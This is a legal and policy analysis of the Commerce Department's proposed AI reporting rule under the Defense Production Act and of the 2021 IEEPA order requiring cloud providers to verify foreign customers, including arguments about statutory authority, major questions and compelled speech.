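However, the draft's threshold applied to each training run, while the order's applied to all of a model's training. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model initially and 5 × 10²⁵ more to refine it, the total of 1.3 × 10²⁶ would exceed the order's threshold. Under the draft, the result would depend on whether the two stages counted as one run or two, which is unclear from BIS's definition of a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data".

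For clusters, BIS changed three things:

- It raised the minimum speed of the network links from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some clusters with slower connections.
- It dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data centre. An owner could no longer stay below the threshold just by dividing a cluster between neighbouring buildings and joining them with fast links.
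- It specified that the maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second was "without sparsity". Some chips can skip calculations that involve zeros, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed that this makes possible. Owners were to use the lower figure.

Section 702.7 does not mention models trained mainly on biological sequence data. BIS planned to cover them in a separate survey, at the lower threshold of 10²³ operations.

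BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The lower bound of zero is odd, because BIS had questioned the leading developers eight months earlier. BIS may not have wanted to reveal their answers. A low number was still plausible, because BIS also thought that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use".

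BIS estimated that the AI reports would take the new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, this is about 333 hours each, compared with its estimate of 14 hours per company for the 2011 telecommunications survey. That survey was to reach about 900 companies, so its estimated total was more than twice as large. The 333 hours of staff time would be a minor expense for a company that can afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

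### Could BIS have made it work?

BIS asked for advice on how often companies should report, how it should collect and store their answers, and where to set the thresholds. Storage mattered because a file describing how each leading developer guards its model weights would help anyone who wanted to steal them. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive", and in 2011 some telephone companies had hesitated to answer its survey because hackers had once broken into the unit that ran it.

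Staff expertise was another difficulty. At a hearing on 25 July 2024, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026), Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler asked Congress for more money for BIS and for authority to bring in technical experts temporarily. She was speaking mainly about export controls, but she signed the AI proposal six weeks later, and red-team results are hard to interpret without people who understand the tests.

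In a public comment for the Center for Data Innovation, *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of compute thresholds. The objection has some force, as the examples above show, but a test based on dangerous abilities would have been hard to apply to a model that did not exist yet. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, accepted the general approach and recommended a voluntary channel through which individual employees and third parties could also report to BIS. This would have helped with an obvious weakness of the draft, which relied on each company's account of itself and gave BIS no independent tests to compare it with.

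### A run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations

Suppose the rule had become final and a company decides in February to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, starting on 10 May. It already has a cluster with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, the run takes 5 million seconds, or about 58 days, and ends on 7 July.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 April | The company emails BIS that it plans a run above 10²⁶ operations. The notification covers its plans up to 15 October. |
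| 25 April | BIS sends its questions. |
| 10 May | Training begins. |
| 25 May | The company's answers are due. |
| 4 June | BIS tells the company that an answer is incomplete. |
| 18 June | The corrected answer is due. |
| 7 July | Training ends. |
| 15 July | The next quarterly notification is due. |

The dates of BIS's letters are invented, since the draft set no deadlines for BIS. The company can start training before it answers any of BIS's questions, because the draft does not require it to wait. In May it can describe its plans, its security and who will hold the weights, but it has no red-team results because the model is still in training.

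It is less clear how BIS would obtain those results later. According to the preamble, quarterly reports would also cover activities in the quarter just ended, so the company would mention the finished run on 15 July and BIS could ask about its tests. But the regulation's instructions for the notification refer only to activities planned for the next six months. A company with no further large runs planned might have argued that it only had to confirm it had nothing to report. BIS could still have sent it an ordinary survey, but a rule meant to reveal dangerous abilities should have made this clear.

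A late decision would also have reduced the warning. If the company had decided on 20 April to begin on 1 May, it could have finished by the end of June, before its first notification was due.

If the company notifies the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) but refuses to answer its questions, it faces the usual consequences of defying a BIS survey: a subpoena, a court order and possible prosecution. Enforcement is harder if the company never notifies BIS, because the existing rules are for people who have received a survey or another request for information, and the draft did not amend them. BIS would first have to learn of the training run, and would then probably send the company a direct request that it could enforce in the usual way.

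None of these steps would stop the run, because neither subsection (a) nor the draft rule gave BIS the power to approve a model, delay its release or require changes to it. A company could truthfully report that its model had failed every red-team test and release it the next day without breaking the rule. Officials who wanted to intervene would need some other power. Kendler told the Senate committee that BIS's surveys inform its use of export controls, and the preamble mentions possible investments in the defense industry, but export controls and investments are indirect ways to deal with a dangerous model already on sale in the United States.

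### The rule that never became final

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never finalized the rule. Trump revoked the 2023 order just over three months after the comment period closed, and in July 2026 the text of part 702 on the BIS website still ended at section 702.6. No company ever had to file a quarterly notification. The only compulsory reporting BIS has publicly described is the survey it sent out in January 2024.

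In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of new models before their release. The order, as quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), states that the framework may not be read as authorizing a mandatory "licensing, preclearance" or permit scheme. Biden's officials could demand answers about a model but had no say over its release, while Trump's order lets officials examine a model before release only if its developer agrees. Two months after the order, senators wrote in the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that a rigorous and predictable process would ultimately need a statute.

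## Does the Defense Production Act cover AI safety reporting?

Trump revoked the 2023 order before any court had ruled on the reporting duty in subsection 4.2(a), so the arguments about the duty's legality come from officials, lawyers, research groups and politicians. Law firms were cautious. Morrison Foerster's client alert, *The AI Executive Order*, set out the DPA's definition of national defense and left open whether the disclosures fit it. Arnold & Porter noted that some critics thought recent uses of the DPA went beyond its original intent. The firm cited John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, who called the order's use of the DPA "a Concerning Expansion".

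The government's case, as BIS presented it in the Federal Register in September 2024, can be put as an argument in five steps:

1. Section 705 lets the president question any person, including a private company.
2. The questions must be necessary or appropriate to administering the Act, which includes studying whether the industrial base can support the national defense.
3. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) are part of that base.
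4. The safety and security of their models affect whether the country can rely on AI for its defense.
5. The government may therefore require the reports.

A critic has to reject one of the first four steps, or show that some other rule of law defeats the conclusion.

### No emergency required

Nobody seriously disputes that "any person" includes an AI company. Early critics objected instead to using the power in peacetime. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) that "there's not a national emergency" on AI. Americans for Prosperity (2024), a conservative advocacy group, called AI "a reality, not an emergency".

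This objection treats the DPA as if it were an emergency statute like IEEPA. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), written for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that section 705 requires no emergency. It argues that, at most, the information must be relevant to national defense as the Act defines it, and calls the public objections to the order "legally dubious".

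They concede that peacetime surveys have been controversial. When President George H. W. Bush signed amendments to the Act in 1992, he complained that collecting industrial data from companies in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans". But in 2003 Congress expressly authorised industry studies without confining them to wartime. President George W. Bush signed that law, and it counts for more than his father's earlier remark.

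### A power that serves other powers

Section 705 is in Title VII, among the Act's general provisions, and several critics conclude that it exists only to support Titles I and III. Mehra (2025) makes this argument most fully in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. Mehra accepts that the wording is broad, but argues that the president's discretion covers only "the enforcement or administration" of the Act. Mehra reasons that since the Act exists to secure goods and services for national defense, the government may ask only for information that serves that purpose.

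Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, describe Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the Act. They were writing about a different plan, under which the Trump administration would have required developers to submit models for review before release. That is more intrusive than requiring developers to answer questions about their models. Ball and Frazier also accept that Commerce may use Title VII to assess the industrial base.

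This concession matters because, under the 2003 amendment, such a study is reason enough for a survey. The ancillary role of section 705 therefore doesn't make the reporting requirement unlawful unless BIS was using the study as a pretext for something else.

Mehra suspects that it was, and argues that the reports seemed better suited to preparing future regulation than to securing supply. As evidence, Mehra quotes passages of the order on discrimination, fraud and the labelling of AI-generated content. Those passages come from the order's general statements of purpose and policy, while subsection 4.2(a) has its own stated aim, the availability of safe and reliable AI. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said that companies "need to meet that bar" before releasing a model. His comment is better evidence for the suspicion, because it describes a condition for release, which a study of the industry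 would not impose.

A court might take this seriously. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked the same department from adding a citizenship question to the census because its official reason was contrived. But the Court also accepted that officials may have unstated motives alongside a genuine reason. BIS's reasons look genuine enough, since the armed forces were already buying products that contained AI, but its case is weaker because it published those reasons almost eight months after sending out the survey.

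### A study with no end

Bullock and colleagues observe that past surveys described an industry at a particular time, and they call the indefinite reporting duty in the 2023 order unusual. Quarterly filings by the same few companies, for as long as they build large models, are arguably supervision rather than a study.

BIS has a good argument for ongoing reporting in the text of section 705, which mentions regulations and record-keeping. A duty to keep records only makes sense over time. BIS also had a practical reason to call its plan an "ongoing assessment", because a survey of AI models can be out of date within months.

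However, these words belong to the general power to administer the Act, while the explicit permission for "industry studies" came later. The general power clearly allows continuing reports, but only if they are linked to something the government does under the Act. The permission for studies supplies that link, but a study normally ends with a report. BIS would have needed to combine the two, for example by treating each quarter's answers as an update to a standing assessment of the industry. This reading is reasonable, although BIS had no earlier AI survey of this kind to cite.

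The objection would not have protected companies for long, because BIS could have sent them a new survey every few months, each of which would have been a separate study. This would have been clumsier but produced much the same information.

### Commercial models and the industrial base

Most models above the order's threshold would have been commercial products, which developers sell to office workers and programmers as well as the armed forces. Critics of the DPA see a danger in counting such products as part of the defense industrial base. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt* warns that a president could describe any industry as tangentially related to national defense, and proposes that Congress approve new interpretations of the Act. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow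 (2026) complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense" under both parties.

BIS's argument is broad. If an industry belongs to the industrial base because defense suppliers use its products, then makers of spreadsheet software belong to it too. But Congress wrote much of this breadth into the Act, which defines the domestic industrial base to include sources that could reasonably be expected to supply national defense needs, even if they do not supply them yet. BIS also cites the Act's finding that the international competitiveness of American industry affects its ability to support the national defense. In CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*, an earlier paper on using the Act for AI, James Baker, a former military appeals judge, stressed that the Act was not limited to military uses.

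There was also a precedent for treating AI as part of the industrial base. Bullock and colleagues cite an August 1994 Commerce Department assessment of the American AI sector. In February 2022 a White House science committee listed "Next-generation AI" and "Safe and/or secure AI" among technologies potentially significant to national security.

Mehra replies that the Act is for tangible needs and shortages, and that AI is not scarce. By Mehra's figures, the AI market produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after Biden signed the order. But section 705 does not require a shortage, and studies are often done to find out whether one exists. High revenue also does not show that a model is secure enough for a weapon. The Act also covers more than physical goods. Its definition of services includes developing a critical technology item, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense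 Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

Mehra also thinks that Trump exceeded the Act when he invoked it for meat-packing plants in 2020, and that Biden did so over infant formula in 2022. This is consistent with Mehra's view of the AI reports, but to accept it, a court would have to read the Act more narrowly than presidents of either party have.

Later events support BIS on this point. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make Anthropic supply its commercial model, Claude, on the Pentagon's terms. Whether or not the threat was lawful, it is hard to argue that a product the Pentagon wanted so much is outside the defense industrial base.

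### Is a dangerous product a supply problem?

A critic quoted by Politico argued that the Defense Production Act is "about production… not restriction". Bullock and colleagues answer that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as moulding or machining parts. They add that BIS has asked about security under section 705 before. Its 2018 assessment of the supply chain for the C-17, an Air Force transport aircraft, has more than ten pages on what manufacturers spent on physical security and cybersecurity.

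The C-17 survey is a good precedent for asking how developers protect their training process and model weights, because BIS asked the C-17's suppliers how they kept intruders out. It is a weaker precedent for asking about red-team results on dangerous abilities, because BIS did not ask whether a customer could use the aircraft to commit a crime. In a study of fertiliser, for example, how much a factory can produce is plainly a question about supply, but how easily a terrorist could turn the fertiliser into a bomb is a question about public safety.

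The government's best reply is that Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defense to cover parts of public safety, including emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act. Morrison Foerster explains that preparedness includes measures to prepare for or minimise the effects of a "hazard" on civilians. Mehra notes that a hazard can be "man-caused" and that the Stafford Act mentions monitoring for the dangers of special weapons. A model that can find flaws in a power grid's software, or help an amateur make a pathogen, could create such a hazard.

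That makes the information relevant to national defense, but the permission for industry studies covers only the *capabilities of the industrial base* to support the national defense. BIS would have had to argue that the country needs to know what a model can do in order to judge whether its vaccine makers and security firms could cope. That argument is plausible for a specific danger such as a pathogen, but more strained for a general question such as whether a model could copy itself.

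A court could have ruled on the reporting questions separately, upholding those about security, reliability and computing clusters while striking down some of those about dangerous abilities. The questions struck down would have been the most valuable ones to people worried about catastrophic misuse.

### Who decides what the words mean

From 1984, the *Chevron* doctrine generally required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended this practice on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about fishing boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

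BIS published its draft rule ten weeks after *Loper Bright*. Under *Chevron*, it could have argued that a standing assessment was a reasonable reading of "industry studies" and expected a judge to defer. After *Loper Bright*, it would have had to persuade the judge that this was the best reading. Judges may still give weight to an interpretation that an agency has held consistently for a long time. BIS had run one-time surveys for decades, so this would have helped it defend those surveys more than quarterly reports on AI.

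The change did limited damage to the government's case because the Court also recognised that Congress can give officials discretion, and cited "appropriate" as an example of a word that leaves them flexibility. Section 705 allows demands that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", which is about as broad as such wording gets. A judge would therefore have decided independently whether quarterly reports can form part of a study, but would probably have let the government largely decide which questions were useful.

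### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, not vague or seldom-used wording. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject the Environmental Protection Agency's claim that the Clean Air Act let it set emission limits by assuming a national shift from coal to cleaner power. Courts consider the history and breadth of the claimed power as well as its significance.

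Mehra thinks the AI reports might have met this test. Companies would have needed specialised staff, and compliance could have delayed products and helped foreign competitors. Mehra also cites the 694 AI bills introduced in 45 states in 2024, 80 of which became law, as a sign of political significance.

The reports themselves would have cost little. Even at an assumed $500 an hour, BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for all the new respondents comes to $2.5 million, or roughly a thousandth of one per cent of the revenue Mehra cites. Companies did not have to wait for BIS, so any delay would have come only from the time staff spent on the answers. The state bills show that AI was politically important, but most rules about an important industry do not raise a major question.

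The wording of section 705 also favours the government. The major questions doctrine is strongest when an agency finds a sweeping power in an obscure phrase, but section 705 explicitly lets the president require reports. A challenger would have had to argue that the major question lay in the subject of the reports, and that the issue was whether Congress had let the president begin supervising the safety of a new technology. BIS's draft gave this argument some support, because it would have let officials ask about any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security".

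In 2023, it was unclear whether the doctrine applied to presidents, because the Supreme Court had developed it in cases about agencies. Mehra wrote only that extending it to presidents was "not inconceivable". Rozenshtein notes that the Court has since used the doctrine against Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on a statute addressed to the president. A future president who relied on section 705 could therefore count less on being exempt from the doctrine.

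### How narrow would a lawful order have to be?

Mehra thinks the DPA has some use for AI. Courts defer more to presidents on foreign affairs and national security, as the Supreme Court did in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), which upheld restrictions on entry to the United States. Mehra expects similar deference to an order that required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities as protection against foreign adversaries. The order would need a close link, or "nexus", to national defense, a focus on specific threats, and measures tied to tangible defense needs.

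Mehra takes the nexus test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), in which the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia rejected an order by President Bill Clinton against government contractors that permanently replaced strikers. The case is weaker support than it looks, because the court rejected the order for conflicting with federal labour law, and no law conflicted with the AI reports in this way. Still, it is sensible to require some link between an order and the purpose of its statute.

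Much of BIS's draft comes close to being lawful by Mehra's own standards. BIS linked its questions to the needs of defense suppliers and specified threats such as biological weapons and automated hacking. Mehra would object that these threats were speculative in 2024, but a large part of the Act's purpose is to prepare for events that have not happened yet, and it takes little effort to study whether a threat is real.

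Mehra also suggests that a president could go further than Biden did and require developers to train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as attacks on defense networks. Section 705 only lets the government collect information, so such an order would have to rest on one of the Act's stronger powers.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. Courts are fairly tolerant when the government makes a business disclose plain facts about what it sells. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed required disclosures of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if they were reasonably related to a legitimate interest and not unduly burdensome. Courts are much stricter when the government makes a business express an opinion.

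Keeping the reports confidential would not have removed the First Amendment issue. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities disclose their major donors to the state's attorney general, even though the state was supposed to keep the names secret. A federal appeals court applied this reasoning to technology companies in *NetChoice v. Bonta* in August 2024. California had required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children and to give them to the attorney general on request. The court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it compelled companies to give opinions on a contested subject.

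Most of what the 2023 order required was more factual, such as the location of a computing cluster or the results of existing tests. The order did not clearly oblige a company to run tests or to say whether its model was acceptable. Describing the measures taken to meet "safety objectives" involves more judgement. BIS's open-ended question about risks to national security comes closest to the California law, because a company might have to call its own product dangerous. BIS could have reduced the legal risk by asking only for specific test records.

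If a court had applied a strict test anyway, the government could have argued that national security is a compelling interest and that confidential reports from at most 15 companies are a limited way to serve it. This defense would have been reasonable, but it might not have succeeded.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that choices made in training a model are protected expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some decisions about which posts to show on a website as expression, but several justices doubted how far this extends to algorithms. The issue would matter greatly if the government ordered a company to retrain a model, but it matters less for a reporting requirement, which leaves the model unchanged.

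### Reports and licences

Bullock and colleagues examined whether a president could use existing powers alone to create a licensing system for frontier AI, under which companies would need the government's permission to train or release a model. Their short answer was no, but they describe how a president might try under Title I of the Act. The president could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met licensing conditions, or order other companies to prioritize different work. They call this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of the Act, and note that no president has used the power to allocate materials since the end of the Cold War. During the pandemic, the government used Title I to increase production, not to prevent it.

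A reporting duty avoids most of these problems. Section 705 expressly authorises demands for information, and courts have long allowed such demands. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may require a report just to assure itself that a company is obeying the law, provided the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably definite and relevant. A licence would decide who may work in a very large industry, so a court could much more easily find that it raised a major question. If a court considered publishing a model to be speech, a licence would also be a prior restraint, the kind of restriction that courts are least willing to allow under the First Amendment.

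The 2023 order drew political attacks despite this difference. Bullock and colleagues cite a comment by 20 states among the documents questioning its legality. Americans for Prosperity quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who feared that the order would "stifle America's technology base". His objection is to the policy and would apply equally to a statute passed by Congress. On the other side, *The White House Chapter*, prepared by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress with the group Governing for Impact, included the DPA among the powers the White House could use to address AI.

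Party positions shifted when Hegseth threatened Anthropic in 2026. Rozenshtein, who thinks Hegseth meant to use Title I, calls the threat an "enormous escalation" from Biden's reporting duty, which Republicans had called overreach. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, protested that Hegseth was misusing the Act. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Warren said Congress passed the Act to mobilise the country's resources, not to give officials "tools to extort American companies". It is consistent to defend Biden's reports and oppose Hegseth's threat, because they rely on different parts of the Act.

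### No lawsuit, no ruling

According to Bullock and colleagues, nobody had sued over the reporting duty as of July 2024, and no company is known to have done so before Trump revoked the order six months later. On 26 January 2024, the day BIS issued its survey, Americans for Prosperity's foundation sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records explaining why the administration had invoked the DPA, but a victory would not have produced a ruling on section 705.

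Few companies besides those that received the survey could have brought the larger case. The leading developers had already made voluntary commitments to the White House, and they probably did not consider a single confidential questionnaire worth a public dispute with the department that controls their exports.

Rozenshtein thinks Biden's use of the DPA for AI makes it harder for a company to argue that the act does not cover AI at all, but a practice that nobody challenged does not bind a court. A court would probably have upheld the January 2024 survey, at least in large part. The quarterly rule was more open to legal challenge, especially its questions about dangerous abilities.

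Congress could make a similar order harder to defend. As reported by a House committee in April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), sponsored by three Republicans and two Democrats, would delete "or appropriate, in his discretion" from the survey power and require that information for an industry study be "essential" to it. The government would lose the wording that helps it most after *Loper Bright*, and officials would have to show that they could not study the AI industry without seeing red-team results. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to answer from $10,000 to $100,000 and send every challenge under the Defense Production Act to the appeals court that decided *Reich*.

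## Emergency powers and the 2021 order on cloud customers

Biden based the 2023 order's requirements for cloud providers on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), so they do not depend on how a court reads the Defense Production Act (DPA). IEEPA is harder to invoke than the DPA's survey power, but a president who meets its conditions can ban a transaction instead of only requiring information about it.

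### How IEEPA works

Congress passed the *International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (IEEPA) in 1977 partly because presidents had stretched an older law. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 gave presidents economic powers for wartime, which they later used in peacetime emergencies. In a 1977 report, which Supreme Court justices quoted in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a House committee complained that presidents had turned one section of the 1917 act into "something quite different from what was envisioned in 1917". Under IEEPA, Congress kept many of the same powers available in peacetime but attached conditions.

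Suppose someone abroad rents a server in Virginia from an American company and uses it to attack a hospital's network. To act on such rentals under IEEPA, the president must first find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and then declare a national emergency over it. He may use the powers only against that threat, and a new threat requires a new declaration.

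The next condition is a foreign interest. The president's main power covers property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest", if the person or property involved is under US jurisdiction. The server rental probably qualifies, since the Treasury's sanctions rules treat contracts and services as property. If an American rented the same server for his own use, there would normally be no foreign interest, so the president could not use this power.

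Once these conditions hold, the president may investigate, regulate or prohibit the rental, among other things. He may also require "any person" to keep a full record of it and supply complete information under oath, before, during or after the transaction. This duty can fall on the American company as well as the foreign customer, and it also covers other information needed to enforce the president's orders.

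Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. He must report to Congress when he first uses the powers and at least every six months afterwards. In practice, the renewal requirement is a weak limit. Chief Justice John Roberts noted in *Learning Resources* that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but needs a two-thirds majority in both houses if the president vetoes it.

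The penalties are far heavier than the DPA's maximum of $10,000 and a year in prison. Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 (before adjustments for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A company could face a $250,000 penalty over a server rented out for $50, or $10 million over a $5 million contract. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

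Congress also denied the president the power to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" personal communications that transfer nothing of value, most humanitarian donations, ordinary travel, and the import or export of information and informational materials. Congress added the exemption for information in 1988 and rewrote it in 1994 to apply "regardless of format or medium of transmission", which extended it to much of what people do online. It does not cover some exports that the government controls for other reasons, such as preventing the spread of weapons.

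In late 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied on the exemption for informational materials to block Commerce Department restrictions on the video app TikTok, which included a ban on hosting the service. A duty to check a cloud customer's identity is easier to defend, because the customer can still publish anything. An order requiring American companies to stop hosting a foreign news site would be much more open to challenge.

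### From freezing hackers' property to regulating cloud companies

On 1 April 2015, President Barack Obama declared the emergency behind the 2021 cloud order in *Executive Order 13694* (2015). He said that cyberattacks from abroad were growing more frequent and severe, and he blocked the property of people responsible for attacks that harmed critical infrastructure, seriously disrupted computer networks, or were used to steal money or trade secrets on a significant scale. The Treasury Secretary was to identify these people in consultation with the Attorney General and the Secretary of State. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015) presented the order as a way to respond to attackers who might be beyond the reach of existing powers.

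Obama amended the order on 28 December 2016, after Russia interfered in that year's presidential election. *Executive Order 13757* (2016) added tampering with information to interfere with elections to the conduct that could be sanctioned. It also blocked the property of people and organizations listed in an annex, including Russia's GRU and FSB intelligence agencies. These were conventional sanctions, in which officials identified a wrongdoer and anyone under US jurisdiction who held its property had to freeze it.

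President Trump kept Obama's emergency in force with the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2017). On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, he used it to issue the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), the 2021 cloud order. The order declares no new emergency and presents its measures as "additional steps" to deal with the existing one. Trump gave the work to the Commerce Department instead of the Treasury, and aimed the order at a whole American industry and all of its foreign customers, most of whom had done nothing wrong. Sanctions only work against people officials can identify, and the cloud order was meant to help officials identify attackers.

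Biden became president the next day and renewed the emergency in March 2021. Without that renewal, the cloud order would have lost its legal basis within months. He was still renewing the emergency in March 2024, after basing his own order's cloud provisions on it.

### Why rented servers were a problem

In the preamble to the cloud order, Trump described foreign hackers who rented American computing power to carry out attacks, then destroyed the evidence and moved to other servers before investigators could obtain records through legal process. Foreign resellers gave these hackers another way to get access and avoid detection.

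The Department of Commerce began work on the rules with a notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), which states that attackers could often supply fake names, government documents and other identification. Trump had not mentioned false names. A later notice with the same main title, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), adds that some resellers might not keep track of their customers' identities.

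A hacker might, for example, open an account through a reseller on Monday under a false name, attack on Tuesday and delete the server on Wednesday. When investigators trace the attack to the American provider a week later, the provider's records may show only the reseller, and the reseller may have only the hacker's email address. Better records might have given investigators a payment or an internet connection to trace, though they would not have stopped the attack.

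Press reports linked the cloud order to the SolarWinds intrusion, which had become public about five weeks earlier. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to a network-management program made by the company SolarWinds and used it to enter the networks of federal agencies and businesses. The timing makes a connection plausible, but Trump did not mention SolarWinds in the order. Checking who rents servers could at most have helped investigators trace any servers the intruders had rented from American companies, and would not have kept the code out of the updates.

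Trump's stated concerns in the 2021 order were the theft of intellectual property and sensitive data, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He did not mention artificial intelligence. Under the planned rules, a cloud provider would have had to check the identity of a foreign company that rented servers to train a language model, as with any other foreign customer, but would not have had to ask about the training.

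### The 2021 order, section by section

**Section 1** gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. This is a know-your-customer rule, a duty on a business to verify who its customers are and keep records of it. The rules had to set minimum standards for documents and procedures, both for opening an account and for maintaining one. Providers would have to keep, at a minimum:

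- the customer's name, address and national identification number
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone details
- the internet addresses from which the customer used or administered the account, with the date and time of each use

The provider would store these records securely and limit other people's access to them. Section 1 did not require the provider to send them to the government. Investigators would still need legal process to see the records, but could expect them to exist.

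Commerce had to avoid placing an "undue burden" on providers. The Secretary could also exempt a provider, a type of account or a type of customer after consulting the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. A provider might, for example, have avoided the identity checks by showing that it followed good security practices that deterred abuse in other ways.

Section 2 allowed the Secretary of Commerce to impose "special measures", which prohibited accounts or attached conditions to them. The Secretary could impose these on a foreign country if a significant number of people there were using American cloud products for cyberattacks, or offering those products to others who did. The Secretary could also impose them on a particular person with an established pattern of such conduct. Restrictions on a country could affect anyone located there, so an innocent business might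 lose its servers because of what others in the country had done. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary had to consider the cost to American providers, the harm to legitimate business, and the effects on national security, law enforcement and foreign policy.

No special measure could take effect until 180 days after Commerce had issued final rules under section 1.

Section 3 gave the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security 240 days to recommend ways for providers to share information voluntarily with one another and with the government, including possible protections from legal liability. Section 4 required Commerce to estimate the programme's cost and include it in its budget requests.

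Section 5 contains the definitions, which determine how much of the industry the rules could cover. An IaaS product provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. The definition includes free trials, whole machines and "virtual" servers that share a machine. An ordinary web-based email account would not count, because its user cannot install an operating system or other software on it.

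A "United States person" means much the same as a "covered U.S. person" in BIS's later draft rule on AI reports, and anyone else is a foreign person. A German student who rents a server while living in Boston counts as a US person while in the country, but becomes a foreign person on returning to Berlin. A hacker abroad could exploit the definition by forming a Delaware company and renting servers in its name. Under section 5, the company would be a US person even if foreigners owned all of it, so section 1 would not require the provider to verify it.

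The definition of "malicious cyber-enabled activities" covers unauthorised attempts to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, networks or the information on them. Training an AI model on rented servers is not in itself such an attempt, so to add training to this framework in 2023, Biden had to rely on what a finished model might help someone do.

Sections 6 and 7 are mostly administrative, but section 7 gave the Secretary of Commerce all the president's IEEPA powers needed to carry out the order.

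### What the order took from banking

In 2021, Commerce acknowledged the resemblance to banking and asked how cloud rules should differ from those of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that fights money laundering. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) likewise compared the planned identification programme to what banks "have had for many years".

The banking rules are based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress passed to make financial institutions keep records useful to investigators. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress strengthened it through the USA PATRIOT Act. Section 326 of that law requires banks to have a programme to identify new customers. Section 311 lets the Treasury impose "special measures" when it finds that a foreign country or bank is a primary money-laundering concern.

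| | Bank rules | 2021 cloud order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | Statutes written for the financial industry | An emergency order under IEEPA |
| Whose identity the business checks | Every new customer | Foreign customers |
| Basic information | Name, address, date of birth, identification number | Name, address, identification number, payment and contact details, internet addresses |
| Reason for special measures | Money laundering | Cyberattacks |

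The cloud order takes wording as well as ideas from section 311. Section 311 requires the Treasury to consider whether the United States has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the country concerned, and what experience American officials have had in obtaining information there. Section 2 of the cloud order contains the same test, with cloud products in place of financial transactions. The requirement to consider any "significant competitive disadvantage" for American companies also comes from section 311.

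The comparison with banks fails because a bank identifies every customer, while Trump's order covered only foreign ones. A cloud provider cannot reliably pick out its foreign customers without checking everyone. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, argued that accurate checks would probably mean collecting and keeping information on every US customer as well. Commerce had already asked about this in 2021.

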